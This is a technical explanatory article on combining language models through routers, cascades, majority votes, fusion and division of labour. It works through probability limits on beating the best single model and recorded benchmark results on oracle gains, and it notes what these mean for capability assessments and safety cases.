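# Combining different language models: when routers, cascades and mixtures outperform their best member

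## Ways to combine language models, and what counts as beating the best one

A language model is a program, trained on text, that writes text in reply to a request. Many services now answer requests with several language models instead of one. The models that such a system can call are its pool, and each is a member. Most operators build these systems to save money, using a small model for easy requests and an expensive one for hard ones. Some also hope for better answers than any member gives alone. In *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference*, a survey of the field, Moslem and Kelleher (2026) conclude that well-designed systems "can outperform even the most powerful individual models". In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found that on tasks with checkable answers, a combination rarely beats its best member unless something in the question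 reliably signals which model to use.

The disagreement matters for safety. If a developer has tested the strongest model in a system and found that it cannot do some dangerous thing, that result leaves open how much more the whole system might do.

Tests of this kind make up a capability assessment, which the developer uses to judge whether a model could cause serious harm. The results often feed into a safety case, which Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, describe as a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated setting. Nuclear power and aviation already use safety cases. A safety case sets out the objectives that the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they hold. Within a safety case, an inability argument claims that the system is too weak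 to cause serious harm even if it tried. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) sets out such an argument for cyberattacks. It starts from accounts of how harm could come about, derives test tasks from them, fixes the test conditions and ties the results back to the main claim. Some versions are very broad, such as a sample claim in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) that covers the system "regardless of how it is modified or used", which would include using it in a pool with other models.

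### Methods of combination

One example can illustrate all the methods. A household gets an electricity bill that looks too high and asks whether the supplier has overcharged it.

A router reads the question and chooses one member to answer it. For example, it might recognise a calculation and pick the member with the best record in arithmetic. It chooses before any member has answered, and only the chosen member receives the question. *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits the typical router into two parts. A predictor gives each member a score that approximates its probability of answering the question correctly, and a selector takes the member with the highest score. A simple predictor can find the past questions most similar to the new one and look up which members got them right. An operator who also cares about price can rank members by (1 − λ)p − λc, where p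 is the predicted score, c is the scaled cost of the call, and λ is a weight between 0 (cost is ignored) and 1 (only cost counts).

A cascade asks a cheap model first and passes the question to a stronger one when the first answer looks doubtful. Designs differ mainly in how they check the first answer. Among those that Moslem and Kelleher describe, FrugalGPT trains a separate scorer for answers, while AutoMix has the small model verify its own answer using a few worked examples. A cascade for programming runs each solution against tests the models wrote themselves. *SWRouter* (2026) notes that a cascade costs less than calling every model, but a single request may still need several calls, while a router needs only one.

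In a vote, several members answer and the system returns the most common answer. If three of five members calculate the same total for a bill, that total wins. Voting suits numbers and multiple-choice answers but not a letter of complaint, since no two members would write the same one.

Routers, cascades and votes are selection systems, which means they output one of their members' answers, so they can't be right on a question that every member gets wrong.

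Fusion can in principle get past that limit, because a model reads several members' answers and writes a new one. One member may have noticed that the supplier only estimated the meter reading, and another that a discount is missing; the fused reply can contain both points. LLM-Blender, an early system of this type, compares candidate answers in pairs, ranks them, and passes the top few to a second model that merges them. (The word has another sense in the literature. Cai, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Behaviors*, use "model fusion" for building the abilities of several source models into one new model, which a developer could then test like any other.)

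Mixture-of-agents is fusion in layers. Three models each draft a reply about the bill, three models each write a new reply given all the drafts, and a last model combines the second-round replies into the final one.

The remaining two methods suit longer jobs. An orchestrator is a model trained to divide a task among members, choosing which member does each step and what that member sees. It might have one member copy the figures from a scan of the bill and another recompute the charge from those figures alone. A third member, shown only the result and the tariff sheet, would look for mistakes. In strong-weak collaboration, a weaker model does most of the work and a stronger one advises, plans or reviews. The stronger model could list the charges worth checking, and the weaker one could then go through three years of bills.

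Working systems often mix these methods, and some designs don't fit neatly into one category. CRE-Router, from Moslem and Kelleher's survey, sorts questions into clusters, routes each cluster to a suitable model, then checks the cheap models' answers and escalates the poor ones. Some cascades give the stronger model the weaker one's answer to correct, a practice familiar from machine translation. R2R switches between a small and a large model from one token (a word or piece of a word) to the next. Correcting cascades and R2R can both produce text that no member would have written from the question alone, so the limit on selection systems does not strictly apply to them.

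### Mixture-of-experts networks

A mixture-of-experts network is a single trained model, despite its name. Some of its layers contain many alternative sub-networks, called experts, and an internal gate activates a few of them for each token. *ScoutRoute* (2026) points out that developers train the gate together with the experts, so they cannot simply attach it to models that different organisations trained separately. An expert also cannot answer a question by itself. The whole network counts as one member of a pool, and a test of the network is a test of all its experts working together. Qwen3-235B-A22B, an open Chinese model that appears in several routing studies, is built this way and uses about 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters for each token.

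*RouterEval* (2025), however, treats routing among language models as a special type of mixture-of-experts in which the experts are complete models and the router picks exactly one.

### Origins

The names overlap because both techniques descend from work on small neural networks around 1990. *Neural Network Ensembles* (Hansen and Salamon, 1990) showed that a group of similar networks could reduce the classification error that remained after tuning. Ten years later, Dietterich's review *Ensemble methods in machine learning* gave the standard condition for a group of classifiers to be more accurate than any of its members. The members must be accurate, meaning better than random guessing, and diverse, meaning that they make different errors on new cases. Meeting this condition does not guarantee a gain. Chen cites later work on classifiers which found that diversity does not ensure one, and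 when one member is much stronger than the others, they can outvote it.

Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues introduced the gate in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (1991). Their training procedure split a vowel-recognition task into parts, each simple enough for a very small expert network. *Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Model Averaging for Conditional Generative Models* (2026) traces the development from that work to the token-level gates inside current language models. Its own method applies the same principle to separate generators of any type, so it is closer to the systems described above.

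Research on combining whole language models began to grow quickly in 2023. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *LLMRouterBench* that the first studies, including LLM-Blender, tried to improve the joint performance of a pool of models. Later studies focused on the trade-off between performance and cost, at first mostly with pools of one small and one large model. By 2025, products including OpenAI's GPT-5 used routing. Researchers also began studying larger pools. RouterBench, a 2024 collection of recorded answers for testing routers, covers eleven models, while Li and colleagues cover 33 and Chen covers 67 from 21 providers.

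### What counts as beating the best one

Researchers usually compare a combined system with its best single model, the member with the highest average score on the task set. The best model can differ between task sets. In Chen's mid-2026 tests of 15 models, Claude Opus 4.8 led on a mix of four easier benchmarks with 92.3%, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 led on the harder MMLU-Pro with 85.0%. Researchers also tend to pick the best single model after seeing the scores, which gives it a slight advantage over any system that has to choose beforehand.

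Li and colleagues measured several yardsticks on the same questions, with models released up to late 2025. The figures are average accuracy in percent.

| | 20 small models, 15 datasets | 13 flagship models, 10 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of member | 48.79 | 53.45 |
| Best single model | 68.01 (Qwen3-8B) | 65.96 (GPT-5) |
| Most accurate router tested | 71.94 | 68.58 |
| Best member for each dataset | 73.10 | 69.16 |
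| Oracle | 91.64 | 85.66 |

A system may do better than picking one of its models at random but still do worse than the best one. In this test, FrugalGPT switched between GPT-5 and a much cheaper model and scored 59.71. Sending every question to GPT-5 would have scored six points more.

The best member for each task type is a harder standard. GPT-5 had the highest average among the flagship models, but on SWE-Bench, a set of repairs to real software, it scored 16.67% against 35.33% for Claude Sonnet 4. With a table of such scores, a person could assign each type of task to the model that does best on it. Among the small models, the most accurate router in both columns beat the best single model by 3.9 points but fell 1.2 points short of this by-hand assignment. Li and colleagues infer that much of what routers gain may come from telling broad domains apart, such as mathematics and code, rather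 than from fine judgements about individual questions.

The oracle is an imaginary selector that always picks a correct answer if any member gave one. Let Y(i, m) be 1 if member m answers question i correctly and 0 if it does not. On N questions, a router that picks member r(i) for question i has accuracy

A(router) = (1/N) Σᵢ Y(i, r(i)),

while the oracle has

A(oracle) = (1/N) Σᵢ maxₘ Y(i, m).

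The maximum is 0 only when every member is wrong. Nobody can deploy an oracle because, as Lu and colleagues note, it must know which answers are correct before choosing. Its lead over the best single model, called the oracle gain, measures the room for improvement. This gain is 23.6 points for the small models in the table and 19.7 for the flagships. The small-model router that beat the best single model by 3.9 points is still 19.7 points behind the oracle.

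None of these yardsticks accounts for how many calls, tokens or dollars each system uses. A vote among three models makes three calls, so comparing it with one call to the best model gives the vote two extra attempts. A matched-compute comparison gives the mixture and the single model the same budget of calls, tokens or dollars. The natural baseline for a three-model mixture is then the best model sampled three times, with its answers merged, which is known as Self-MoA. A mixture that beats one call to its best member can lose to three calls to that member, and earlier research that Chen summarises found that this often happens.

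Two systems matched on the number of calls they make can still spend very different amounts. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the same listed prices per token when Li and colleagues tested them, but the same set of questions cost $416 with GPT-5 and $769 with Gemini.

Matching the best member's quality for less money is a different claim from exceeding its quality, although one router can support both at different settings. Avengers-Pro, the most accurate router in the flagship column, can be adjusted to trade accuracy against cost. At one setting it scored 66.21 for $87, against 65.96 for $126 with GPT-5 alone, which is a saving of about 30% with hardly any gain in accuracy. At another it scored 68.58 for $124, a gain of 2.6 points with hardly any saving. Many published results are claims about savings, and some of those systems also lose a little quality. Moslem and Kelleher give "97% of GPT-4's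 quality at 24% of the cost" as a typical way to report such a result. A system like this may be well worth using, but its score is not evidence that it can do anything its strongest member cannot.

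## What probability theory allows a combined system to gain

How much a combined system can gain depends on how its members' errors overlap. The co-failure rate, written β, is the share of questions that every member gets wrong. A selection system cannot score above 1 − β. Fusion and division of labour can exceed this limit, but are not guaranteed to.

### The limit on selection systems

Suppose each member has given one answer to every question in a test. On a share β of the questions, all of these answers are wrong. A router, vote or cascade must output one of them, so it fails on that whole share and can succeed only on the rest:

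A(selection) ≤ 1 − β.

The oracle reaches this limit exactly, because it is right whenever at least one member is. If a is the accuracy of the best single model, the oracle gain G is

G = (1 − β) − a = (1 − a) − β = Pr[best single model wrong] − β.

For example, suppose the best of five models gets 80 of 100 questions right, and all five fail on 5. For each of the other 15 questions the best model gets wrong, at least one other model is right, so the oracle scores 95, a gain of 15 points. The gain is zero only if no other model is ever right where the best one is wrong.

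The possible gain can be small even when β is low. If the best model already scores 96% and β is 3%, a perfect selector could add just one point. Unlike the oracle, real selectors also replace some of the best model's correct answers with wrong ones. A selector's gain is the share of questions on which it corrects the best model, minus the share on which it introduces an error. If a router in the five-model example corrects the best model on 6 of the 15 available questions and introduces errors on 4 others, it scores 82.

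Shipp and Kuncheva (2002), in *Relationships between combination methods and measures of diversity in combining classifiers*, described the same oracle for groups of classifiers. They called it an abstraction, useful only as a possible upper limit for real methods. Chen credits Kuncheva's work for this limit and applies it to language models.

Chen also turns the limit into a test that an operator can run before building anything. The operator grades every member's answers to a random sample of questions and counts the questions that all members got wrong. The Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard statistical method, then gives a lower bound on β. If every member fails on the same 10 of 100 questions, β is at least 4.9% with 97.5% confidence. If the pool's best model scores exactly 85%, any selection system could then gain at most 10.1 points on questions of that kind. If that gain would not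 justify the cost of the extra calls and engineering, the operator can decide not to build the system.

The limit holds for a fixed set of answers. A language model can give a different answer when asked the same question again, so a system that asks a member twice has one more answer to choose from and may have a lower β. Chen counts debates among models as selection systems if the final output is one of the members' answers. If the members revise their answers after reading each other's, the β of their first answers no longer limits the result.

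Lucky guesses can also make the limit look too high. Ten members that guess at random on a question with four options will all be wrong only 0.75¹⁰ = 5.6% of the time, so the oracle would score 94%. *Native Language Identification using Stacked Generalization* (2017), a study of classifiers that infer a writer's first language, uses a stricter oracle to reduce the influence of a single lucky classifier. It counts a question as answered only if the correct label is among the N labels with the most votes.

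With only two models, a larger difference in quality lowers the maximum oracle gain at a given average accuracy. The oracle gain is the share of questions that the weaker model gets right and the stronger one gets wrong, so it cannot exceed the weaker model's accuracy or the stronger model's error rate. Two models that each score 75% could gain up to 25 points, while a pair at 85% and 65%, with the same average, could gain at most 15. *Quantifying Diversity of Thought* (2026) states the general rule that, at a fixed average accuracy, each extra point of difference between the two models lowers the maximum gain by half a point. Real pairs will usually fall well short of the maximum. If their errors are independent, the equal pair gains 0.75 × 0.25, or 18.8 points, and the unequal pair gains 0.65 × 0.15, or 9.8 points.

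### What pairwise correlations leave out

Researchers often describe a pool's diversity by its average pairwise error correlation, which measures how strongly one member's errors predict another's. This average and the members' error rates are enough to calculate β for two members, but Chen shows with an example, adapted from a classical fact about probability distributions, that they are not enough for three or more.

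Each column of the table gives a possible joint distribution of errors for three models, X, Y and Z, that each answer half of the questions correctly. In every column, the errors are pairwise independent, so knowing that X is wrong doesn't change either Y's or Z's individual probability of being wrong.

| Models that are wrong | β = 0 | β = 1/8 | β = 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/4 | 1/8 | 0 |
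| X only | 0 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| Y only | 0 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| Z only | 0 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| X and Y | 1/4 | 1/8 | 0 |
| X and Z | 1/4 | 1/8 | 0 |
| Y and Z | 1/4 | 1/8 | 0 |
| X, Y and Z | 0 | 1/8 | 1/4 |

In every column, each model is wrong on half the questions and both models in each pair are wrong on a quarter, so every pairwise correlation is zero. The oracle still scores 100% in the first column, 87.5% in the second and 75% in the third. The three models are fully independent only in the middle column. In the other two, knowing whether any two models are wrong is enough to determine whether the third is, and comparing models two at a time cannot detect this.

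Blending the columns can produce any β between 0 and 1/4 without changing the pairwise figures, so an operator who wants to know β has to count the questions that all members get wrong.

### Errors with a shared cause

Chen uses a common-shock model to show why this matters more as pools grow. With probability π, a question defeats every member at once. On all other questions, each member errs independently with probability α₀. The co-failure rate for m members is then

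β(m) = π + (1 − π)α₀^m.

The first term covers the questions that no member can answer, and the second covers those that all members happen to miss independently. As m grows, the second term shrinks towards zero while the first stays the same.

Suppose π is 5% and α₀ is 20%. Each member's overall error rate is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 24%. The table compares β in this pool with β in a pool of fully independent members with the same error rate.

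| Members | β with shared failures | β with full independence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 24% |
| 2 | 8.8% | 5.8% |
| 3 | 5.8% | 1.4% |
| 5 | 5.03% | 0.08% |
| 10 | 5.00% | 0.00006% |

The second member raises the oracle's accuracy by 15 points, the third by 3, and all further members together by less than one. The pairwise error correlation in this pool is only about 0.17, which could easily mislead an operator into expecting a worthwhile gain from adding many more models.

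A more careful operator might estimate β from the correlations with a standard statistical model, the single-factor Gaussian copula. It assumes that every member's result depends on one shared, bell-shaped measure of difficulty plus independent noise. Each member therefore has some chance of success on even the hardest question, so the estimated β falls towards zero as the pool grows. The estimate is exact for two members, but it can be too low by any factor for large pools with shared failures. In a simulation where 5% of questions were too hard for every member, Chen found the estimate more than ten million times too low.

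Some kinds of dependence have a less extreme effect. Chen also simulated members whose errors cluster on hard questions, but without a fixed group of questions that they all get wrong. The estimate was then about four times too low for 53 members. The extreme result therefore comes from the block of questions that no member can answer, and adding members of the same kind does not shrink that block.

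The common-shock model simplifies, because real questions do not divide neatly into impossible and ordinary ones. It can show the direction of the error but not its size, and Chen's measured values of β range from near zero to about 13% depending on the task. Some shared failures may also have nothing to do with the models, as when a wrong answer key marks correct answers wrong. For programming problems, Chen guarded against this by keeping only those whose accepted solution passed the grader.

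A rough calculation by Chen supports the same conclusion without assuming any shared failures. If each model's quality on each type of question were an independent draw from a bell curve with spread s, the oracle gain would grow with the number of models, m, roughly as s√(2 ln m). Going from 10 models to 100 would raise the gain by about 40%, while doubling the spread would double it. Correlated errors would further reduce the benefit of a larger pool.

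### Majority votes

A vote needs no router and no information about which member is good at what. The basic result about its accuracy is Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. It assumes that one of two possible answers is correct and that each voter independently picks it with the same probability p. If p is above one half, the majority of a larger (odd) number of voters is more likely to be correct, and the probability approaches 1 as the group grows. If p is below one half, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be correct, so a single voter does best.

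For three models that are each right 70% of the time, the vote succeeds if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 78.4%.

With nine such models it would reach 90.1%. Three independent models at 40% would vote to only 35.2%.

The picture changes when one member is much better than the others. Take independent models at 90%, 60% and 60%. The vote is right in these cases:

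- all three are right: 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 32.4%
- the strong model and exactly one weak model are right: 2 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 43.2%
- only the two weak models are right: 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 3.6%

The total is 79.2%, almost eleven points below the strong model alone. The two weak models rescue 3.6% of the questions, but they outvote a correct answer on 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 14.4%. In general, if the strong model has accuracy p and each of its two partners has accuracy q, the vote beats the strong model only when

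(q / (1 − q))² > p / (1 − p).

If the strong model is 90% accurate, the right side is 9, so each partner must be more than 75% accurate for the vote to beat it. Giving the strong model more weight than the other two combined would prevent weaker partners from lowering the score, but the vote would then always match the strong model's answer and score exactly 90%.

Theoretical guarantees for voting are often much weaker than they sound because they compare the vote with the average member. *How many classifiers do we need?* (2024) reviews several. In the simplest, the vote's error rate is at most twice the members' average error rate, and in some cases it is exactly twice as high. Under an additional "competence" condition, the vote always does better than the average member. The vote among models at 90%, 60% and 60% beats their 70% average by nine points, but an operator who can use the 90%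 model alone would get better accuracy from it than from the vote.

Errors that overlap also affect votes differently from the oracle. Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, gives an exact formula for a vote among three models, which counts as right when at least two of them are:

vote gain over the best member = 1 − B − 3D + 2β.

B is the best member's accuracy, and D is the share of questions that both models in a pair get wrong, averaged over the three pairs. 3D counts a question once if exactly two models miss it and three times if all three do, because the question then appears in all three pairs. Each such question is only one error for the vote, so the formula adds 2β to correct for the two extra counts.

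With B and D fixed, a higher β therefore improves the vote but lowers the oracle's score. In the three columns for models X, Y and Z, the vote scores 25%, 50% and 75%. The last figure equals the limit for that column. Two errors on a question are enough to make the vote wrong, so a third error on the same question doesn't lower the vote's score, and it leaves one fewer error to fall on other questions.

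*Is Independence Good For Combining Classifiers?*, by Kuncheva, Whitaker and colleagues, lists all 28 ways in which three classifiers can each get exactly 6 of 10 objects right. The accuracy of their majority vote ranged from 40% to 90%, compared with 64.8% for independent classifiers. In three of the 28 cases, every pair had the same moderate positive dependence, but all three classifiers failed together on 0, 1 and 2 objects, and the vote scored 40%, 60% and 80% respectively. With 100 objects, the vote beat the figure for independent classifiers in 41% of the 36,151 possible cases and did worse than a single classifier in 31%. Pools whose members tended to fail on different objects did better on average, but only strongly negative dependence guaranteed an improvement.

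These were counts of possible cases and did not show which ones are common in practice. Kim tested every trio of language models from pools of 20 to 30. In each trio, another member correctly answered at least one question that the best member missed, but the vote beat the best member in only 9.95% of trios on MMLU-Pro, 4.68% on TruthfulQA (questions about common misconceptions) and 0.61% on MuSiQue (questions that require several facts from supplied documents).

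Philosophers have also criticized Condorcet's claim that a large enough group is almost certain to be right. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, argue that this conclusion results from unjustified premises, because voters' independence and their competence are in tension. They accept the more modest conclusion that larger groups are more reliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes rival theorems in which very large groups remain fallible or a small group is best.

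The common-shock model illustrates the tension between competence and independence. If π = 5% of questions defeat every member and each member's error rate on the rest is α₀ = 20%, members are 76% accurate overall, but their errors are not independent. Errors are independent within the ordinary questions, but no member is competent on the questions that defeat everyone. A majority vote is 85.1% accurate with three members and 93.1% with nine. Larger groups get closer to 95% but never exceed it.

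Smoother forms of dependence can be just as limiting. Chen gives a formula from earlier work for the case where each member has a hidden score, partly shared with the others, and is right whenever that score is above zero. If each member is 70% accurate and any two members' scores have a correlation of 0.5, a vote among even an unlimited number of members would be only about 77% accurate, less than three independent members would achieve.

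With more than two possible answers, the most common answer can win without a majority. If two of five models give the right total for a bill and the other three give three different wrong totals, the right total wins. This helps on questions with many possible mistakes, provided the models make different ones.

### How fusion and division of labour escape the limit

Averaging probabilities lies between voting and fusion. Suppose a question has three options, and one model gives them probabilities of 50%, 10% and 40% while another gives 10%, 50% and 40%. The first model would pick option one and the second option two, but the averages are 30%, 30% and 40%, so the combined answer is option three. If option three is correct, the combined system is right even though both models are wrong. However, *Ensembling Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), a study of models for data in tables, proves that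 a weighted average can never overturn a unanimous answer.

Fusion can go further because the fusing model reads the members' replies, including their reasoning. In the electricity-bill example, one member might correct the total only for the estimated reading and another only for the missing discount. Both totals would be wrong, but a model that reads both replies could apply both corrections.

Fusion can also spoil answers that were already correct. Let k be the share of questions it gets right among those that at least one member answered correctly, and r the share it gets right among those that every member missed. Its accuracy is

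A(fusion) = (1 − β)k + βr.

The fusing model's accuracy exceeds 1 − β only if βr is larger than (1 − β)(1 − k), meaning that it corrects more questions than it loses. Suppose β is 10% and the fusing model correctly answers a fifth of the questions that every member missed, which adds 2 percentage points to its accuracy. To exceed the 90% limit, it would also have to keep the right answer on more than 97.8% of the questions that some member got right, including those that only one member got right. If the best single model scores 80%, keeping 87% would be enough to beat it.

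There is little evidence on the size of r. *Quantifying Diversity of Thought* found that pooling the votes of two models produced negligible repairs of questions both had missed. Pooling votes ignores the content of written answers, so fusion might do better. However, some repairs may come from the fusing model solving the question itself on a fresh attempt rather than from combining information, and a matched-compute comparison would give the best single model an extra attempt too.

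Division of labour escapes the limit in another way, because the members never produce complete answers for a selector to choose from. Imagine two models and a task that requires both a sound plan and correct execution. Model A plans well, with a 90% chance of success, and executes badly, with a 10% chance. Model B is the reverse. If success in planning and in execution are independent, the chances of completing the task are as follows:

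| Arrangement | Calculation | Success |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 0.9 × 0.1 | 9% |
| B alone | 0.1 × 0.9 | 9% |
| Oracle choosing between two whole attempts | 1 − 0.91² | 17.2% |
| A plans, B executes | 0.9 × 0.9 | 81% |

Tested alone, each model succeeds on just 9% of tasks. Both fail on 82.8% of tasks when they work separately, so a system that selects between them can succeed on at most 17.2%. Dividing the labour between them raises the success rate to 81%. To reach that rate alone, Model A would need 18 independent attempts and a perfect way to recognise a successful one.

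The table rests on three assumptions:

- Within an attempt, success in planning is independent of success in execution.
- A's attempt and B's attempt are independent of each other.
- B executes A's sound plans as reliably as it executes in general.

With numbers this extreme, the two independence assumptions hardly matter. Two events that each have a 90% chance must occur together at least 80% of the time, whether or not they are independent, so A and B working together succeed on at least 80% of tasks. Each model alone succeeds on at most 10% of tasks, the success rate of its weaker skill, so the oracle succeeds on at most 20%.

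The assumption about handing over the plan matters much more. A's plan may leave out details that B needs, or call for a method that B cannot use. If B can use only a share h of A's sound plans, the success rate falls to 0.81h. This still beats the oracle if h is above 21%, but these losses compound in longer tasks. If each of ten handovers preserved everything important 95% of the time, all ten would succeed in only about 60% of tasks.

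Models with more similar skills also have less to gain. If A plans successfully 90% of the time and executes successfully 70% of the time, and B is again the reverse, each completes 63% of tasks alone. Dividing the work still gives 81%, but an oracle choosing between whole attempts would now reach 1 − 0.37² = 86.3%. Dividing the work therefore no longer exceeds 1 − β, although it succeeds on some tasks that both models would fail alone. It beats the best single model only if B can use more than 78% of A's sound plans. If one model were better at both planning and execution, assigning each step to the model with the higher success rate would gain nothing.

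The limit on selection also applies to single steps. In the original example, if A and B each draft a plan and their errors are independent, both plans are bad 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% of the time, so even a perfect selector would have a sound plan in only 91% of tasks. The same holds for execution, so a system that chose perfectly at both steps would complete 0.91² = 82.8% of tasks. Having A plan and B execute comes within two points of that, and it requires knowing only which model is better at each step.

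## Evidence from recorded answers: how often another model is right where the best one is wrong

Without building a router, an operator can measure how much a perfect selector, or oracle, would gain. Every model answers every question, a grader marks the answers, and the operator stores the marks in a table with one row per question and one column per model. From this table, the operator can calculate the best single model's score, the oracle's score and β, the share of questions that every model missed.

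The method is cheap because a single table can test any number of selection rules. Chen spent about $270 on model calls for all the reported experiments, including one with 67 models. Storing the replies as well as the grades makes grading mistakes easier to fix. Chen's first grader looked for the first letter of an answer and got Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy wrong by 26 points. Chen then regraded the stored replies without calling any model again.

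### Gains measured in mid-2026

The table converts Chen's main results from rates into numbers of questions. The last column gives 95% intervals for β in brackets.

| Test | Models | Questions | Best model right | Only other models right | All models wrong | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mix of four easier benchmarks | 15 | 480 | 443 | 21 | 16 | 3.3% (1.9–5.4) |
| MMLU-Pro | 15 | 200 | 170 | 24 | 6 | 3.0% (1.1–6.4) |
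| MATH-500 | 67 | 330 | 276 | 37 | 17 | 5.2% (3.0–8.1) |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 63 | 52 | 6 | 5 | 7.9% (2.6–17.6) |
| GPQA-Diamond, multiple choice | 52 | 130 | 110 | 20 | 0 | 0% (0–3) |

On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, the best single model scored 83.6% and the oracle 94.8%. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the scores were 84.6% and 100%. On the programming problems, where Chen ran each solution against tests, they were 82.5% and 92.1%. Across the five benchmarks, between 55% and 100% of the questions that the best model missed had a correct answer from at least one other model.

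The programming gain of nearly ten points comes from only six problems. The rows also use different pools, and a larger pool has more chances to get each question right, so the values of β do not rank the subjects by difficulty.

Two of the gains may be too large or too small for other reasons. Chen ran out of budget before the newest reasoning models had finished GPQA-Diamond and left them out, which probably lowered the best single score and inflated the gain. The top score on MATH-500, 83.6%, is low for such an old benchmark, so the automatic grader may have rejected some correct answers. If it did so for every model, it would have raised β.

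Lu and colleagues found oracle gains of 11.4 to 37.2 points on five other collections of recorded answers, with pools of 9 to 112 models.

Chen's MATH-500 results also test how well β can be estimated from pairwise correlations. The single-factor copula predicts 2.1%, but the measured value is 5.2%, about 2.5 times as high (90% interval 1.7 to 3.4). The estimate was accurate for random pairs of models but fell further short as the pool grew. The copula also underestimated β in Chen's most extreme simulation, by much more. An earlier version of the analysis, which used an unsuitable measure of correlation, put the factor at 32, a figure Chen now calls spurious.

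Choosing models from different developers reduced the overlap in errors only slightly. On the easier mix, the average error correlation was 0.53 between models from the same developer and 0.46 between models from different ones. On MMLU-Pro, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38.

### The same questions without answer options

The GPQA-Diamond result might suggest that for every science question, some model can answer correctly without guessing. Chen tested this by asking 79 of the questions again without the answer options. A panel of five language models judged the written replies.

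| | Multiple choice | Free response |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 66% | 51% |
| Best model | 91% | 77% |
| Questions that every model missed | 0 of 79 | 10 of 79 |
| β | about 0 | 12.7% (6.2–22.0) |

Lucky guesses explain much of the difference, because if 52 models guess among four options, at least one will almost always be right. A β of zero on a multiple-choice test is therefore weak evidence that any model knows the answer to the hardest questions.

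The oracle gain, however, hardly changed, from about 9 points over the best model with the answer options to about 10 without them, because both accuracies fell by about the same amount. The gain on written answers is probably more useful, since fewer of the correct answers behind it can be lucky guesses.

Some of the ten shared failures may come from the questions or the judging rather than a lack of knowledge. A question written for multiple choice can become ambiguous when the options are removed, and the judges may have rejected correct answers. The judges agreed well (kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, ranged from 0.73 to 0.92, where 1 is perfect), but they could still have made the same mistakes.

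### Why an oracle computed from noisy marks is too high

Guessing is only one reason a model's answers can vary between attempts. A table with one answer per model counts a lucky success the same as a reliable one, but a router can at best pick the model most likely to succeed.

Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Capability Frontier*, tried to measure this more realistic limit. They ran 21 models from nine developers, mostly released in 2025, on 16 benchmarks, with ten attempts per model at each question. If p(i, m) is the true probability that model m answers question i correctly, the best possible router scores

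(1/N) Σᵢ maxₘ p(i, m).

Nobody can observe p directly. It can be estimated by the share of the ten attempts that succeeded, but taking the highest share favours models that got lucky. Suppose all 21 models have exactly a 50% chance on some question, and their attempts are independent. The best record among the 21 will average about 79%, even though no choice of model can do better than 50%. Economists call a similar effect in auctions the winner's curse, because the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated what the prize was worth.

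For models of equal ability with bell-shaped scores, Fowler and colleagues derive an approximate size for the error:

error ≈ σ √(2 ln L / G),

where σ is the spread of a model's results from one attempt to the next, L is the number of models and G is the number of attempts. Four times as many attempts halve the error, while adding models increases it.

They corrected the error in two ways. First, they computed the oracle from different numbers of attempts, fitted a curve to its decline, and estimated the value it would approach with unlimited attempts. They had only ten attempts, and in simulations a simple curve fitted well only from about 50, so they used a more flexible one. Second, they used a statistical model that gives each question a difficulty and a topic, and each language model an aptitude for each topic. It estimates the chances of success from all the results together, so one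 lucky streak affects them less. They tested both methods on artificial data for which they knew the right answer.

The correction lowered the oracle only slightly on average, from 89.4% to 88.8%, but on BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, it lowered it from 53.6% to 49.1%. Most models succeed or fail fairly consistently on a given question. Their consistency averaged 83% on a scale from 0% (every question is a coin toss) to 100% (the result never changes).

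Fowler and colleagues also calculated how well a perfect judge could score if it saw the answers before choosing. The scores below are averages over the 16 benchmarks.

| System | Average score |
|---|---|
| Best model for each benchmark | 82.4% |
| Best model for each question, chosen before answering (corrected) | 88.8% |
| Perfect judge, one answer from each model | 91.7% |
| Perfect judge, ten answers from each model | 95.2% |

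The oracle in Chen's tables corresponds to the perfect judge choosing from one answer per model. By that measure the gain is 9.3 points, but a perfect router could obtain only 6.4 of them. The other 2.9 points, almost a third of the gain, come from luck that can't be predicted from the question. A system that checks finished answers, such as a cascade, could in principle still obtain some of those points.

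The corrected gain also varies widely, from 0.7 points on TruthfulQA to 5.0 on GPQA-Diamond and 15.9 on MedCalcBench, a set of medical calculations. The GPQA-Diamond figure is a third of Chen's, mainly because the best single model here scored 94.0%.

The 82% in the paper's subtitle, "Benchmarks Miss 82% of Model Performance", is the reduction in errors with a perfect judge and ten answers from each model. It is an average of the reductions on each benchmark, so removing the last few errors from an easy benchmark counts as a 100% cut. The overall average error rate falls from 17.6% to 4.8%, a cut of 73%.

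To get that result, the system would have to make 210 calls for each question and recognise a correct answer whenever one appeared. Fowler and colleagues say they assume a free judge that makes no errors. Even with a free judge, the system would be about 55 times as expensive as the best single model, based on their cost figures. In a matched-compute comparison, that model would also get 210 attempts and the same judge, and some of the gain would probably disappear. The corrected gain of 6.4 points avoids this problem because it allows only one attempt by one model.

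All eleven authors list the company Martian as an affiliation, and six of them co-wrote an earlier paper arguing for systems that coordinate expert models, so the headline result warrants a close look, though their correction lowers the estimated gain.

### How much of the gain survives repeated answers

Other researchers have used repeated answers to ask whether the gain is real at all.

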